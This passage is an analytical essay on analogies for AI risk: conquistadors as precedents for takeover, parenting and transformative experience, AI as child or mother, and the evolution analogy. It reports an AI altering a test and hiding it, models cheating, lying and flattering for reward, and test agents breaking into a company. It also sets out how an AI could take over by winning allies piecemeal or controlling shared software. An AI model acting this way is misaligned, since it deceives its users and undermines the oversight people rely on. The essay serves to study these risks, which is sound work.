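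The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) raise the speculative possibility that humans and AI might eventually function as one integrated individual, and evolve as a unit, as each comes to depend more on the other. If that happened, it might no longer make sense to ask which one controls the other.

The bacterium and its host had linked interests because they reproduced together. A bacterium that damaged its host reduced its own chance of being passed on. People and AI systems have no such tie at present. A company can copy an AI system without any person having a child, and it can replace the system every few months. For this comparison to hold, people would probably have to link their interests with those of AI systems deliberately, through law or ownership. The bacterium also lost its independence in the merger. Human mitochondria, the bacterium's descendants,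 retain 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands.

The biophysicist and philosopher Gregory Stock offers a looser form of the cooperative case. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), he argues that AI would have no need to get rid of humans because they are extremely useful to it. This may be true for quite a long time, but it protects people only while AI needs them, just as a living wage protects workers only while somebody needs their work.

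### The conquistadors

In the comparison with conquest, both sides are intelligent and have aims. In November 2026, The New York Sun reported that Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the arrival of superintelligence with the wrong aims should be compared to Europeans colonising the Americas. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already given the most detailed version of the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

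He was responding to people who thought that an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples are three commanders from the early sixteenth century.

| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | about 500 at landing | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Aim | to rule the Aztec empire | to rule the Inca empire | to hold the ports that controlled trade |
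| Local allies | tens of thousands by the final battle | Inca factions, including some generals | rivals of the rulers he attacked |
| Epidemic | smallpox, after the first year | before he reached the emperor | no important part |
| Time taken | two years to the fall of the capital | one year to take the capital, forty for full control | under ten years for the main ports |

Cortés landed in 1519 and destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. He was acting illegally, and the Spanish governor later sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. By then he had entered Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people, and taken the emperor hostage. He left 200 men there, marched to the coast, defeated the governor's force and recruited the survivors. When he returned, the city's people rose against him, and he fought his way out with heavy losses. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state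 hostile to the Aztecs, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies who had won it for them.

Pizarro arrived in Peru as a civil war was ending. He told the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months before killing him. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did.

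According to the essay, European technology helped but does not fully explain the Europeans' success. Steel armour protected Cortés's men but did not make them invulnerable, and their supply of gunpowder was limited. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had already dealt with unfamiliar peoples in Africa and the Canary Islands, while their opponents had never met anyone like them. An AI might get the same strategic and diplomatic advantage from intelligence instead of experience.

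In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey by becoming the leader they expect others to follow, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the newcomer can start small. For AI, he suggested a conflict between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the group with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

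### What the historians change

Matthew Barnett raised the first objection to this account in a comment on the essay, arguing that Old World infections had destroyed American societies before the Spanish fought them. He noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to those infections, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

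The dates partly support each of them. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital and seized the emperor, so it cannot explain how he got that far, but it did weaken the city before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and set off the war over the succession. Without it, Pizarro would have met a united empire. Afonso's victories owed nothing to disease, but he wanted only ports. Withdrawing the caveat altogether therefore seems too strong.

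Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), object more broadly to the picture of a few exceptional Europeans outwitting empires. Spanish expeditions routinely sought local allies and seized rulers, so Cortés needed no special genius to try either. Restall largely credits disease, steel weapons and, above all, divisions among Indigenous peoples, who had their own reasons to fight. The Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down an old enemy and saw the Spaniards as useful auxiliaries. Patel (2026), in *How did a few hundred Spanish soldiers topple two empires?*, puts the Indigenous share of the conquistadors' forces at 99 percent, yet still describes the conquests as the work of an alien force. Much of the evidence for Spanish brilliance also comes from Spaniards, who, as Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, wrote to present their conquest as a just war.

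Chance also mattered, and Kokotajlo himself says that the conquistadors came close to being wiped out several times. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. In 1517 the Maya killed about half the men of another expedition, to Yucatán, and the Spanish then took until the 1540s to conquer the north of the peninsula. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Even Afonso, whose plan the essay treats as complete by 1513, failed that year to capture Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea to his rivals.

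The Spanish conquest of Yucatán probably took so much longer partly because there was no single emperor to kidnap. This matters for AI because the modern world has no single emperor either. But nearly every government and company relies on some of the same software, and controlling it could give an attacker an advantage similar to capturing an emperor.

Kokotajlo's modest conclusion still holds: a small newcomer does not need more power than everyone else combined, because it can use other people's. The importance of Indigenous allies strengthens that point. Leaders in Mexico made a series of separate bargains with the Spanish, many of them sensible at the time, rather than one collective decision about whether to admit them. The AI equivalent to watch for would be companies, parties or armies that each accept help from an AI system to beat a rival. The historical record does not support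 the suggestion that a slight advantage in cunning is usually enough, or any estimate of how often such attempts succeed.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, adds the Normans and the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided the continent by negotiating among themselves. Their rivalry did not protect the people they ruled, which suggests that competing AI systems might not keep one another in check.

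The analogy to Europeans' arrival in the Americas can also cast us as the Europeans. Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares people today to Europeans in about 1500, who depended for news of the Americas on adventurers with strong incentives to exaggerate. Some adventurers described a few profitable islands, some whole continents, and some a Fountain of Youth. In this version AI is the territory rather than an invader, so the advice is to treat explorers' reports with caution but not to assume that the most modest one is right.

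### An arrival that people bring about

People select an AI's training data, test its loyalty, decide where to use it and own the machines it runs on. The Aztecs had no such control over Cortés before he landed. Conitzer acknowledges a similar difference in his ant analogy, and it is the most important disanalogy for every comparison in this group except, perhaps, the plant that somebody creates and releases. It directly affects the conclusion because humans, the weaker party, start with control over AI and would have to lose it.

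The usual reply is that making something does not ensure control of it. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. In much of this training, they score what the system does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it learns whatever gets a high score. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods of this kind, gave a series of lectures in November 2026 on where such training leads. According to the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

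Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Persuasion about users whose AI made a test easier instead of solving the problem. When they objected, it apologised, then did the same thing again and hid what it had done. Soares says people should think of such systems more as "a strange alien organism" than as a traditional computer program. These are anecdotes, and altering a test is far less serious than seizing a capital, but they show that a system can represent what its users want and still do something else.

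A larger example came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the episode went almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions are large, since Cortés treated people as obstacles and sought complete control from the start. Korman would add that people noticed the attack and responded. Christiano worries that later systems will leave less time to respond. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there is a high risk of AI overpowering governments within three years.

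Owning the machines may not be enough either. Russell told the Estonian site ERR Novaator that nobody can simply switch off a clever AI. A working off switch would need a cryptographic stop code that the system could not break, alter or leave out when copying itself. People would have to finish this engineering work in advance, and the Aztecs had no equivalent task.

One variant of the conquest story tries to include human choice by supposing that Europeans had arrived in the Americas as servants, on terms set by their hosts, and that each household gained by employing them. Supporters of the comparison say the hosts should still have worried, because the servants would have kept growing in number, skill and importance until the terms no longer bound them. Critics reply that capable newcomers can often get what they want through lawful trade, which is cheaper and less risky than war. This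 argument depends on the newcomers continuing to gain more from the existing laws than from replacing them.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that arguments about rogue AI miss the main danger, which is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. Perfect control would not remove that danger, because someone could use obedient AI to conquer other people, much as a ruler could use an army of conquistadors.

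Even people who expect AI to bring enormous change disagree about whether its aims will be acceptable. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation in which Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well far more capable AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Pizarro also seemed peaceful until he had the Inca emperor within reach, so good behaviour from a party that has had no chance to do harm is weak evidence of good intentions. But the emperor could meet Pizarro only once, whereas developers can give the same AI system thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave before they give it a real one. They learn little from this if the system can recognise which opportunities are staged.

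## The view that humanity is like an unprepared parent

Because companies are building advanced AI on purpose, some people prefer to compare its arrival to the birth of a child rather than to an invasion. Expectant parents cause the arrival and have some time to prepare, but they don't know what the child will be like. Writers use family metaphors to make three separate claims, with the family roles assigned differently in each.

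| Claim | Parent | Child | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rehearse | Society | The AI revolution | Prepare early and expect to keep adjusting |
| AI needs raising | Developers, or everybody | The AI system | Take care over what it learns and from whom |
| Humanity is still growing up | A superintelligence, or nobody | Humanity | Mature quickly, or build an AI that looks after people |

### Expecting triplets

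The East Boston Social Centers, a community organisation, makes the claim about rehearsal in an undated essay, *You are pregnant. So am I*. The writer describes how a couple prepared for their son: they found new doctors, took birthing classes, arranged parental leave, bought a car and a car seat, and asked grandparents to help with child care. They spent about five hours assembling the crib, including an hour building it the wrong way. The writer calls this preparation essential but says the couple were still not prepared, because they could not know what their child would need until they were looking after him.

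Society, on this account, is expecting at least triplets, and they could arrive any day. It also has nobody to ask, since no one has been a parent before and the best advice comes from someone who once adopted a pet. The pet is social media, and its lesson is to notice unintended consequences earlier and respond faster. A third of all venture capital in 2023 went to AI start-ups, which the writer compares to spending heavily on the delivery without having a car seat to bring the baby home in. The preparations that the essay recommends are:

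- research into the risks of AI, the changes facing workers and their wider effects
- institutions that can adapt rapidly to new information
- ways to stop the wealth and influence of AI companies from overriding the public good
- international cooperation, so that companies cannot simply move to the country with the weakest rules
- an education system redesigned for different jobs, with more history, philosophy, civics and social science
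- a stronger civil society, with new cultural norms and far more money for social research and development
- economic policies that spend AI-generated wealth on wellbeing
- the political will to do all this before the harm is visible

The best thing about the list is that many of its items would be useful whether AI turned out well or badly. Its weakness is that it has no order of priority. Engineers can design car seats because they know what happens to an infant in a crash, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about advanced AI. A human baby also arrives within a few weeks of a known date and stays weak for years, so parents can learn while their mistakes are still small. There is no agreed date for the arrival of advanced AI, and it could be powerful soon afterward.

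*parenting AI*, a personal essay from 2023, recommends a different kind of preparation. Before having a son, the writer read books on parenting, made the home more welcoming and gave up bad habits. The writer asks whether humanity has considered which of its habits it would be afraid to pass on. This advice to set a good example makes sense only if AI learns from how people behave.

### Choosing to become a vampire

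The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that parents cannot know beforehand what parenthood will be like. The first chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, begins with a thought experiment in which a person has one chance to become a vampire, permanently, through a painless bite. Vampires are immortal and strong and have senses that humans lack, but they drink blood (from farm animals, in this version) and avoid sunlight. The person's friends have all accepted the offer. They say they would never go back, but that they can't explain their new life to a human.

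Paul argues that the person cannot choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because only vampires know what being a vampire is like. The friends' enthusiasm is less helpful than it sounds, because becoming vampires has changed what they want.

An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned without it. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, is a small example. An experience is personally transformative when it changes what a person cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative in the full sense when it does both, and she thinks having a first child usually does.

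This is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which says that the rational act is the one with the highest expected value. To calculate an act's expected value, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, illustrates the problem with a bet on a coin. Heads wins a slice of toast with Vegemite, a strong-tasting Australian spread, and tails costs £1. If losing £1 is worth −1 and the toast is worth *V*, the bet's expected value is ½*V* − ½, so it is worth taking only if *V* is greater than 1. For someone who would love the toast, *V* might be 5 and the bet worth +2. For someone who would hate it, *V* might be −5 and the bet worth −3. A person who has never tasted Vegemite knows the odds exactly but doesn't know *V*, so they can't calculate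 the bet's expected value.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) makes the same argument about children. Suppose a person rates a childless life at 60 out of 100. They should have a child if life with one would rate 90, but not if it would rate 20. Paul thinks nobody without a child can rationally assign that number, even approximately. Looking after a niece does not help much, because it doesn't produce the attachment, exhaustion and hormonal changes that come with having one's own baby.

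Cautious decision rules face the same difficulty. Under maximin, for example, people choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but they still need to know how bad each outcome would be. Maximin can also have strange results. *What you can’t expect when you’re expecting* (2013), a blog post with almost the same title as the paper, gives the example of Suzy, who believes that she would love to have a baby. If bitterly regretting a child is the worst possible outcome, maximin requires Suzy and everyone else to stay childless.

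Paul thinks people should stop claiming to have known how having children would turn out, but she does not conclude that they should avoid having them. In her view, the best remaining basis for accepting or refusing a transformative experience is whether one wants to discover who one will become.

### Asking other parents

Many people think that Paul gives up too early. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, repeats its writer's view, held since 2013, that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child. The obvious way is to find out how parenthood went for others.

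Paul accepts that testimony and statistics provide some information, but thinks they lead to an awkward choice. Many studies find that parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with their lives than people without children, although the evidence is mixed. Suppose Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy. If she stays childless because of the average, her own feelings count for nothing, which Paul finds bizarre. If she instead assumes that she will be one of the lucky parents, she has no good evidence for this.

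Pettigrew replies that Sally can use other people's experiences as evidence about herself. She doesn't know what value she would put on parenthood, but she can treat this like any other uncertain fact and give each possible value a probability. In his example, a survey of people like her finds that 70 percent put a high value on being a parent and 30 percent a low one. If the high value is 90 points and the low value is 20, parenthood has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, which is more than the 60 points for a childless life. If the survey had split evenly, parenthood's expected value would have been 55, and a childless life would have been the better choice.

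The survey is useful to Sally only because the respondents resemble her. If she learned that they disagreed with her about everything else, she should stop relying on it. Consulting such a survey seems a good answer to the problem of unknown value, at least for choices that many people have made before. Paul still objects that such a decision would not be authentically one's own. Pettigrew answers that Sally consults the survey to learn about her own values, and does not simply obey the majority.

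A survey can't settle what to do when the experience changes the person's values. Suppose somebody now gives parenthood 40 points and childlessness 60, mainly because of time with friends, but knows that as a parent they would give parenthood 90. Pettigrew proposes deciding with a weighted sum of both sets of values. For each outcome, the person multiplies the value that each self living through it would give it by a weight, then adds the results. Staying childless would not change the person's values, so that outcome remains at 60.

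| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Parenthood | Childlessness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50 | 60 | no child |
| 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 | a tie |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 60 | child |

The result depends on the weights, which Pettigrew says the formula does not supply. Giving less weight to future selves with very different values has some appeal. A left-wing voter would not want her vote today to reflect the views of the right-wing pensioner she may become. But a person who always did this would be chauvinistic about their present values, and might turn down parenthood only because parents care about different things. Giving every moment of life equal weight can favour future selves too much. A person who became an immortal vampire would have far more moments as a vampire than as a human, so the vampire's opinion would nearly always decide the choice.

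Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to how Pettigrew measures values. Pettigrew's later work uses a standard method based on gambles. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If a person is indifferent between something and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the best outcome and a 25 percent chance of the worst, that thing is worth 7.5. The method assumes that people care about a risk only because of its possible outcomes. But mountaineers partly value a climb because it is risky, and Randell thinks the same is true of some other transformative choices. This is a fair point about climbers, and perhaps about some new parents, but it probably matters less for public decisions, since few people would value a risk to their whole society for its own sake.

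### A society with nobody to ask

Pettigrew's survey has no counterpart for advanced AI. Societies that went through earlier technological revolutions are like parents who raised a different child, and if AI reaches every country at the same time, no country will have experience to share before the others need it.

The testimony that does become available may resemble that of the vampire friends. Someone who has come to depend on an AI companion may sincerely report being happier, and may also no longer value the human company they gave up. The New Statesman notes that those who are already vampires see the things that might make a person miserable about being one, such as the diet of blood, as inevitable.

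Weighing present against future selves is also harder for a society. Suppose today's citizens rate the present world 60 and a world without paid work 40, while people brought up without paid work would rate their own world 90. The arithmetic is the same as for the reluctant parent, but the ratings come from different people, and later generations may greatly outnumber those alive now. If everyone counted equally, this would justify almost any change that left its survivors content, while counting only the present generation would have ruled out many changes that people are now glad of.

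However, Paul's argument covers less of the AI debate than the pregnancy metaphor suggests. It concerns choices that depend on what an experience would be like, and she accepts that other considerations can sometimes outweigh this. If Australia paid tourists a large sum to try Vegemite, they could sensibly accept without knowing the taste. Similarly, people don't need to know what life alongside superintelligence would feel like to give a very low value to human extinction, or to losing their home after losing their job. The hard part is estimating how likely these outcomes are. Paul's problem does apply to subtler questions, such as whether people would enjoy a life in which machines did everything important better than they could.

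Another difference is that people can try AI on a small scale, whereas even one bite of durian has the full flavor. A school, for example, can try an AI tutor for one term and then stop.

Who makes the choice matters too. A couple mostly choose for themselves and their child, while a handful of companies and governments may make choices about advanced AI for everyone. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, whose work the New Statesman describes, thinks it is vital that people have some control over any decision that may transform them. Wanting to discover who one will become may be a good reason to accept such a change, but it is a poor reason to impose one on other people.

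### Whether preparation helps real parents

The couple in the pregnancy essay were already expecting a child, so they no longer faced Paul's question of whether to have one. They still had to work out how to prepare for something they couldn't imagine. Researchers have tested ways to prepare real parents, so parenthood is one of the few analogies in the AI debate whose advice can be checked in controlled trials.

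*A Meta-Analytic Study of Couple Interventions during the Transition to Parenthood* (2010) combined 21 controlled studies of programmes for couples who were expecting a baby or had just had one. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, written *d*. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant does better than 50 percent of the comparison group when *d* is 0, and the percentage rises with *d*.

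| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Share of the comparison group that the average participant outdoes |
|---|---|---|
| Couple communication | 0.28 | about 61% |
| Psychological wellbeing | 0.21 | about 58% |
| Couple adjustment | 0.09 | about 54% |

The programmes helped only a little. They had stronger effects when they ran for more than five sessions, took place both before and after the birth, and were led by professionals. *Identifying Effective Components in Preventive Parenting Behaviour Change Interventions* reports effects of a similar size. It combined 79 studies with almost 15,000 participants, from expectant parents to parents of four-year-olds, and the average effect was 0.28 on parenting and 0.25 on the children's outcomes.

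Trials have had mixed results. *Antenatal small-class education versus auditorium-based lectures to promote positive transitioning to parenthood* found that small classes had no significant effect, compared with lectures, on parenting stress or on how well the parents worked together. Parents in the small classes had slightly lower general stress at six months, but the paper describes the difference as too small to matter clinically. In an earlier trial, reported in *Improved Child Mental Health Following Brief Relationship Enhancement and Co-Parenting Interventions*, two brief programmes reduced the usual decline in relationship satisfaction over the child's first two years, among women and among men at high risk of such a decline.

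*Preparing parents for parenthood*, the plan for a later trial, suggests that the average effects were probably small because some parents would have coped well anyway, so a programme could not help them much. Programmes aimed at high-risk parents tended to do better. The content of ordinary classes may also be a problem. *The transition to parenthood for Australian heterosexual couples* notes that most antenatal education covers pregnancy, birth and the physical care of infants, and that new mothers report feeling well educated yet psychologically unprepared. Realistic expectations seemed to help the couples in that study, while those with no clear idea of what lay ahead tended to have a harder time.

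The trials measured what an extra course added to ordinary preparation, not the total value of preparing, since parents in the comparison groups generally had doctors, relatives and car seats too. A society that has not yet arranged the equivalent of a doctor might gain far more from its first efforts.

The most useful finding for AI is probably that support for parents should continue after the birth. Parents can then practise on real difficulties, and a government could likewise learn more from supervising AI systems in use than from planning for imaginary ones. This would favour permanent institutions with trained staff over a single commission that reports and then disbands. But this approach requires time to learn after advanced AI arrives. If the change were abrupt and irreversible, only preparation done beforehand would help, and the evidence for antenatal classes on their own is weaker.

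### The machine as a child

Some writers mean the family metaphor more literally, and say that people should raise AI. Alan Turing suggested something like this in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed programming a machine to simulate a child's mind, which he thought would be easier than simulating an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher would use reward signals to make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals to make it less likely. Turing expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. He had tried to teach one child machine himself, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

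Modern training partly fits this description, although developers first train a system to predict enormous amounts of human writing and use rewards later. Turing used the comparison to discuss how to make a machine intelligent, while most people who use it today are more worried about how to make the machine good.

Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, think it much more plausible that AI will be dangerous because people fail at parenting it than because it resembles the Terminator. They draw on radical and queer theories of parenting, which expect children to turn out very different from their parents, and propose five principles:

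1. Plan for AI that will learn from an unjust world.
2. Use ideas about parenting to bring a wider range of people into the field.
3. Allow for AI radically different from ourselves.
4. Remember that AI depends on physical things, including mines and human bodies.
5. Reconsider how much control people should have over AI.

Developers can apply the first principle straight away. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users of Twitter in 2016 and was producing racist messages within a day. The last principle is more troubling, because parents gradually give up control for reasons that nobody has shown apply to AI. Children have a claim to run their own lives, and most become adults who can be trusted to do so. Croeser and Eckersley themselves point out an important difference between children and AI systems. A child who learns a lesson remains the same person, whereas retraining a system may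 discard much of what it had learned before.

In his 2025 book *Raising AI*, the computer scientist De Kai, who built an early online translator, argues that we are all AI's parents. He says AI copies the public as children copy their parents, so people should set a good example, for instance by engaging with a wider range of material online. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review, accepts the metaphor but argues that De Kai has picked the wrong parents, since children also copy classmates and neighbours. Parents take responsibility for a child, control its early surroundings and shape its values before it goes out into the world, and users of AI can do almost none of this. The review casts the engineers who train the systems as the early parents and the companies that deploy them as the later ones. It compares users to the neighbourhood and regulators to the child protection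 service, which is often short of money and steps in only after the parents have failed.

This division of roles seems about right, though the neighbours can have more influence than the review allows. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it flatter people excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame. Users had rewarded flattery, but OpenAI decided to train on their ratings and could undo the result. Advice to set a good example is harmless as long as it doesn't distract from the people who can change the training.

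Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, comes close to treating training as an upbringing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company trains Claude with a constitution, a document that explains values and the reasons for them rather than only listing rules. He compares it to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. He also reports an experiment in which researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The problem went away when the researchers told Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks.

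A parent might have predicted the first half of this result, since children can live up to a bad name. Few parents would have thought of the cure. The experiment suggests that character is a useful idea for predicting what training will do, but that experience with children is an unreliable guide to what developers should do about it. Developers also have methods that no parent has. They can make a thousand copies of the child, test each one separately, look inside it and go back to last week's version. Against this, a child inherits a capacity for affection and shame that evolution shaped over a very long time, while an AI system gets whatever it picks up from human writing and later training. (People who compare AI to a chimpanzee or a golden retriever are partly arguing about what it would bring with it before anyone raised it.)

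AI has become skilled much faster than anyone could raise a child. Amodei notes that three years before he wrote, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and that some of the best engineers he knows now leave almost all their coding to it. By contrast, Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* follows people who raise digital creatures from birth to adolescence, and one of these people decides that teaching twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years. Drawing on the novella, the philosopher Catherine Stinson suggests in *Raising an AI Teenager* that people who have raised AI well might trust it to make its own decisions, as they would a competent teenager. But a teenager earns trust through years of small decisions with limited consequences, and companies may hand large decisions to AI long before it has such a record.

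### Humanity as the child

Amodei compares humanity to an adolescent rather than a parent, and takes his essay's title from that comparison. In the film *Contact*, based on Carl Sagan's novel, an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks AI is about to give humanity enormous power, and that it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to handle it. He wants companies to test and monitor their systems, and governments to begin with limited laws that force companies to be open about risks, then go further if stronger evidence of danger emerges.

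The metaphor captures the mismatch between power and judgement well, but it is too reassuring. Nearly all teenagers reach adulthood. Their brains mature on their own, and the adults around them have been through the same thing. Humanity has no adults to turn to (Amodei says he wishes we had the aliens' answer) and no known process that makes civilisations wiser on schedule. Amodei believes the odds are good if people act decisively. He may be right, but the survival rate of teenagers is no evidence for it. Teenagers also can't put off growing up, but Amodei's claim that humanity's passage is inevitable needs separate evidence, because it depends on competing companies and countries building the technology if one refused.

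At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to the mother rather than the child. He argued that trying to keep an AI more intelligent than humans submissive would not work, and that developers should give it something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. A mother gets out of bed when her baby cries because she cares about the baby, even though she could easily overpower it.

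Like India's protection of the Sentinelese, a mother's care shows that the stronger party need not be dangerous. Bartha's question about what produced the result in the source case has a less encouraging answer. Mothers care for babies largely because evolution favoured parents whose children survived, through hormones, touch and a strong response to crying. AI systems have no such history, and Hinton said that he did not know how to build the equivalent. The instinct is not fully reliable in humans either. Paul mentions that many parents have postnatal depression, and some neglect or harm their children. Our species can survive these failures because there are many mothers, but humanity might have only one AI in that role.

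The baby's control is also narrower than Hinton's description suggests. Babies can get food and comfort, but they don't decide where the family lives. Similarly, a society that adopted Hinton's plan might be safe and well looked after but have very little say in what happened to it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

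*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to address this by describing a better parent. A good parent lets children make small mistakes in a protected setting, withdraws support as they become more competent, respects values that differ from its own and puts their lives before its own. On this view, a superintelligence should aim to increase human agency as civilisation matures. The writer also dislikes calling AI the child, because children usually outlive and replace their parents, and the metaphor could make replacing humanity sound natural.

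That worry is reasonable, but reversing the roles means that people hand over authority first and depend on getting some of it back. When AI is the child, people start with authority and can give it up gradually as they see how the system behaves. Human parents give authority back partly because they have to, since their children grow as strong as they are and the law sets an age at which children may leave. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, which would also judge whether they had matured. Relatives, teachers and courts can step in when a human parent does harm. Humanity would have to set up something with the same power before accepting an AI parent, because afterwards it might need the parent's permission.

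## The view that analogies mislead, and the replies to it

Analogies to factories, conquistadors and newborn babies suggest very different futures for AI, and Matthew Barnett thinks people should mostly stop arguing from any of them. In a 2024 essay, he collected ten comparisons from the debate about AI risk, including Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to an alien species. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had compared predicting future AI to predicting how octopuses will behave before they exist, with only their ancestor, the sea snail, to study. Geoffrey Hinton had compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, since everybody loses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had compared AI to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it escapes.

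Barnett complains that listeners learn almost nothing from these analogies about how real AI systems work, yet come away feeling that somebody has a detailed and credible model of future AI, when nobody does. He doesn't object to all of the analogies in every setting.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

According to Barnett, people use analogies to explain a new idea, to evoke a picture, or to supply an example in a reference class. He doesn't object to the first two uses as long as nobody treats the explanation or the picture as an argument. He accepts a reference class as evidence only if whoever builds it hasn't left out inconvenient cases.

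In an interview with Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off its owner's face as an adult, however well the owner brought it up. As a test, Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that AI could turn on its makers, because one case establishes a possibility. But it doesn't show that this is likely, because choosing a dangerous animal assumes the answer.

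Some readers replied that the retriever is the more selective example, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers repeatedly adjust AI systems to behave well, which is closer to breeding dogs. This exchange is better than the original comparison because it is about what produced the behaviour. Dogs are gentle because people bred the gentle ones for many generations. But an AI system, unlike a puppy, might work out which behaviour its developers are testing for.

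Barnett also thinks that people who fear AI apply a double standard to analogies. They readily explain why AI is unlike Google Maps, whose behaviour engineers wrote out in code. He agrees, but wants them to examine the chimpanzee analogy just as critically.

### Evolution as a model of training

Barnett's second example, natural selection, has led to a longer and more technical dispute. Selection favoured genes that left more surviving copies, but the people it produced want food, sex, company and status, and few of them try to have as many descendants as possible. Those desires led to children reliably enough among our distant ancestors, but often don't now that contraception is available. By analogy, developers might train an AI to pursue one goal and get a system that pursues another, with no visible difference until circumstances change.

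Nate Soares of MIRI uses the comparison to support a further prediction, that some AI will quickly become far more capable in many fields at once and its good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow. People in this debate call that jump the "sharp left turn", and they point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one character expects the first general AI to have goals nothing like those its makers trained it for, much as people would see no reason to keep DNA if another format suited them better. The other, Simplicia, replies that experience flatly contradicts this, because developers routinely train systems for very specific tasks.

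Quintin Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when Filan (2023) interviewed him about shard theory, an approach that compares AI training with how people learn during their lives. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that the evolution analogy wrongly treats the ancestral environment as the setting where humans were trained and the modern world as the setting where they were put to use after training. A child born today learns in the modern world from birth, through rewards and the brain's prediction errors, so no one was trained in the first setting and then moved to the second. Hunter-gatherers and city-dwellers are therefore separate training runs of roughly the same design, and their different behaviour is unsurprising. To support Soares's side, a case would have to show the same trained system changing its behaviour in a new setting.

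Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning in a single lifetime. The two comparisons pair the parts like this:

| In AI training | Source: evolution | Source: one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the adjustments | Natural selection | Learning in the brain |
| What it adjusts | Genes | Connections between brain cells |
| What it favours | Surviving descendants | Reward and accurate prediction |
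| What results | A newborn that can learn | An adult with values |

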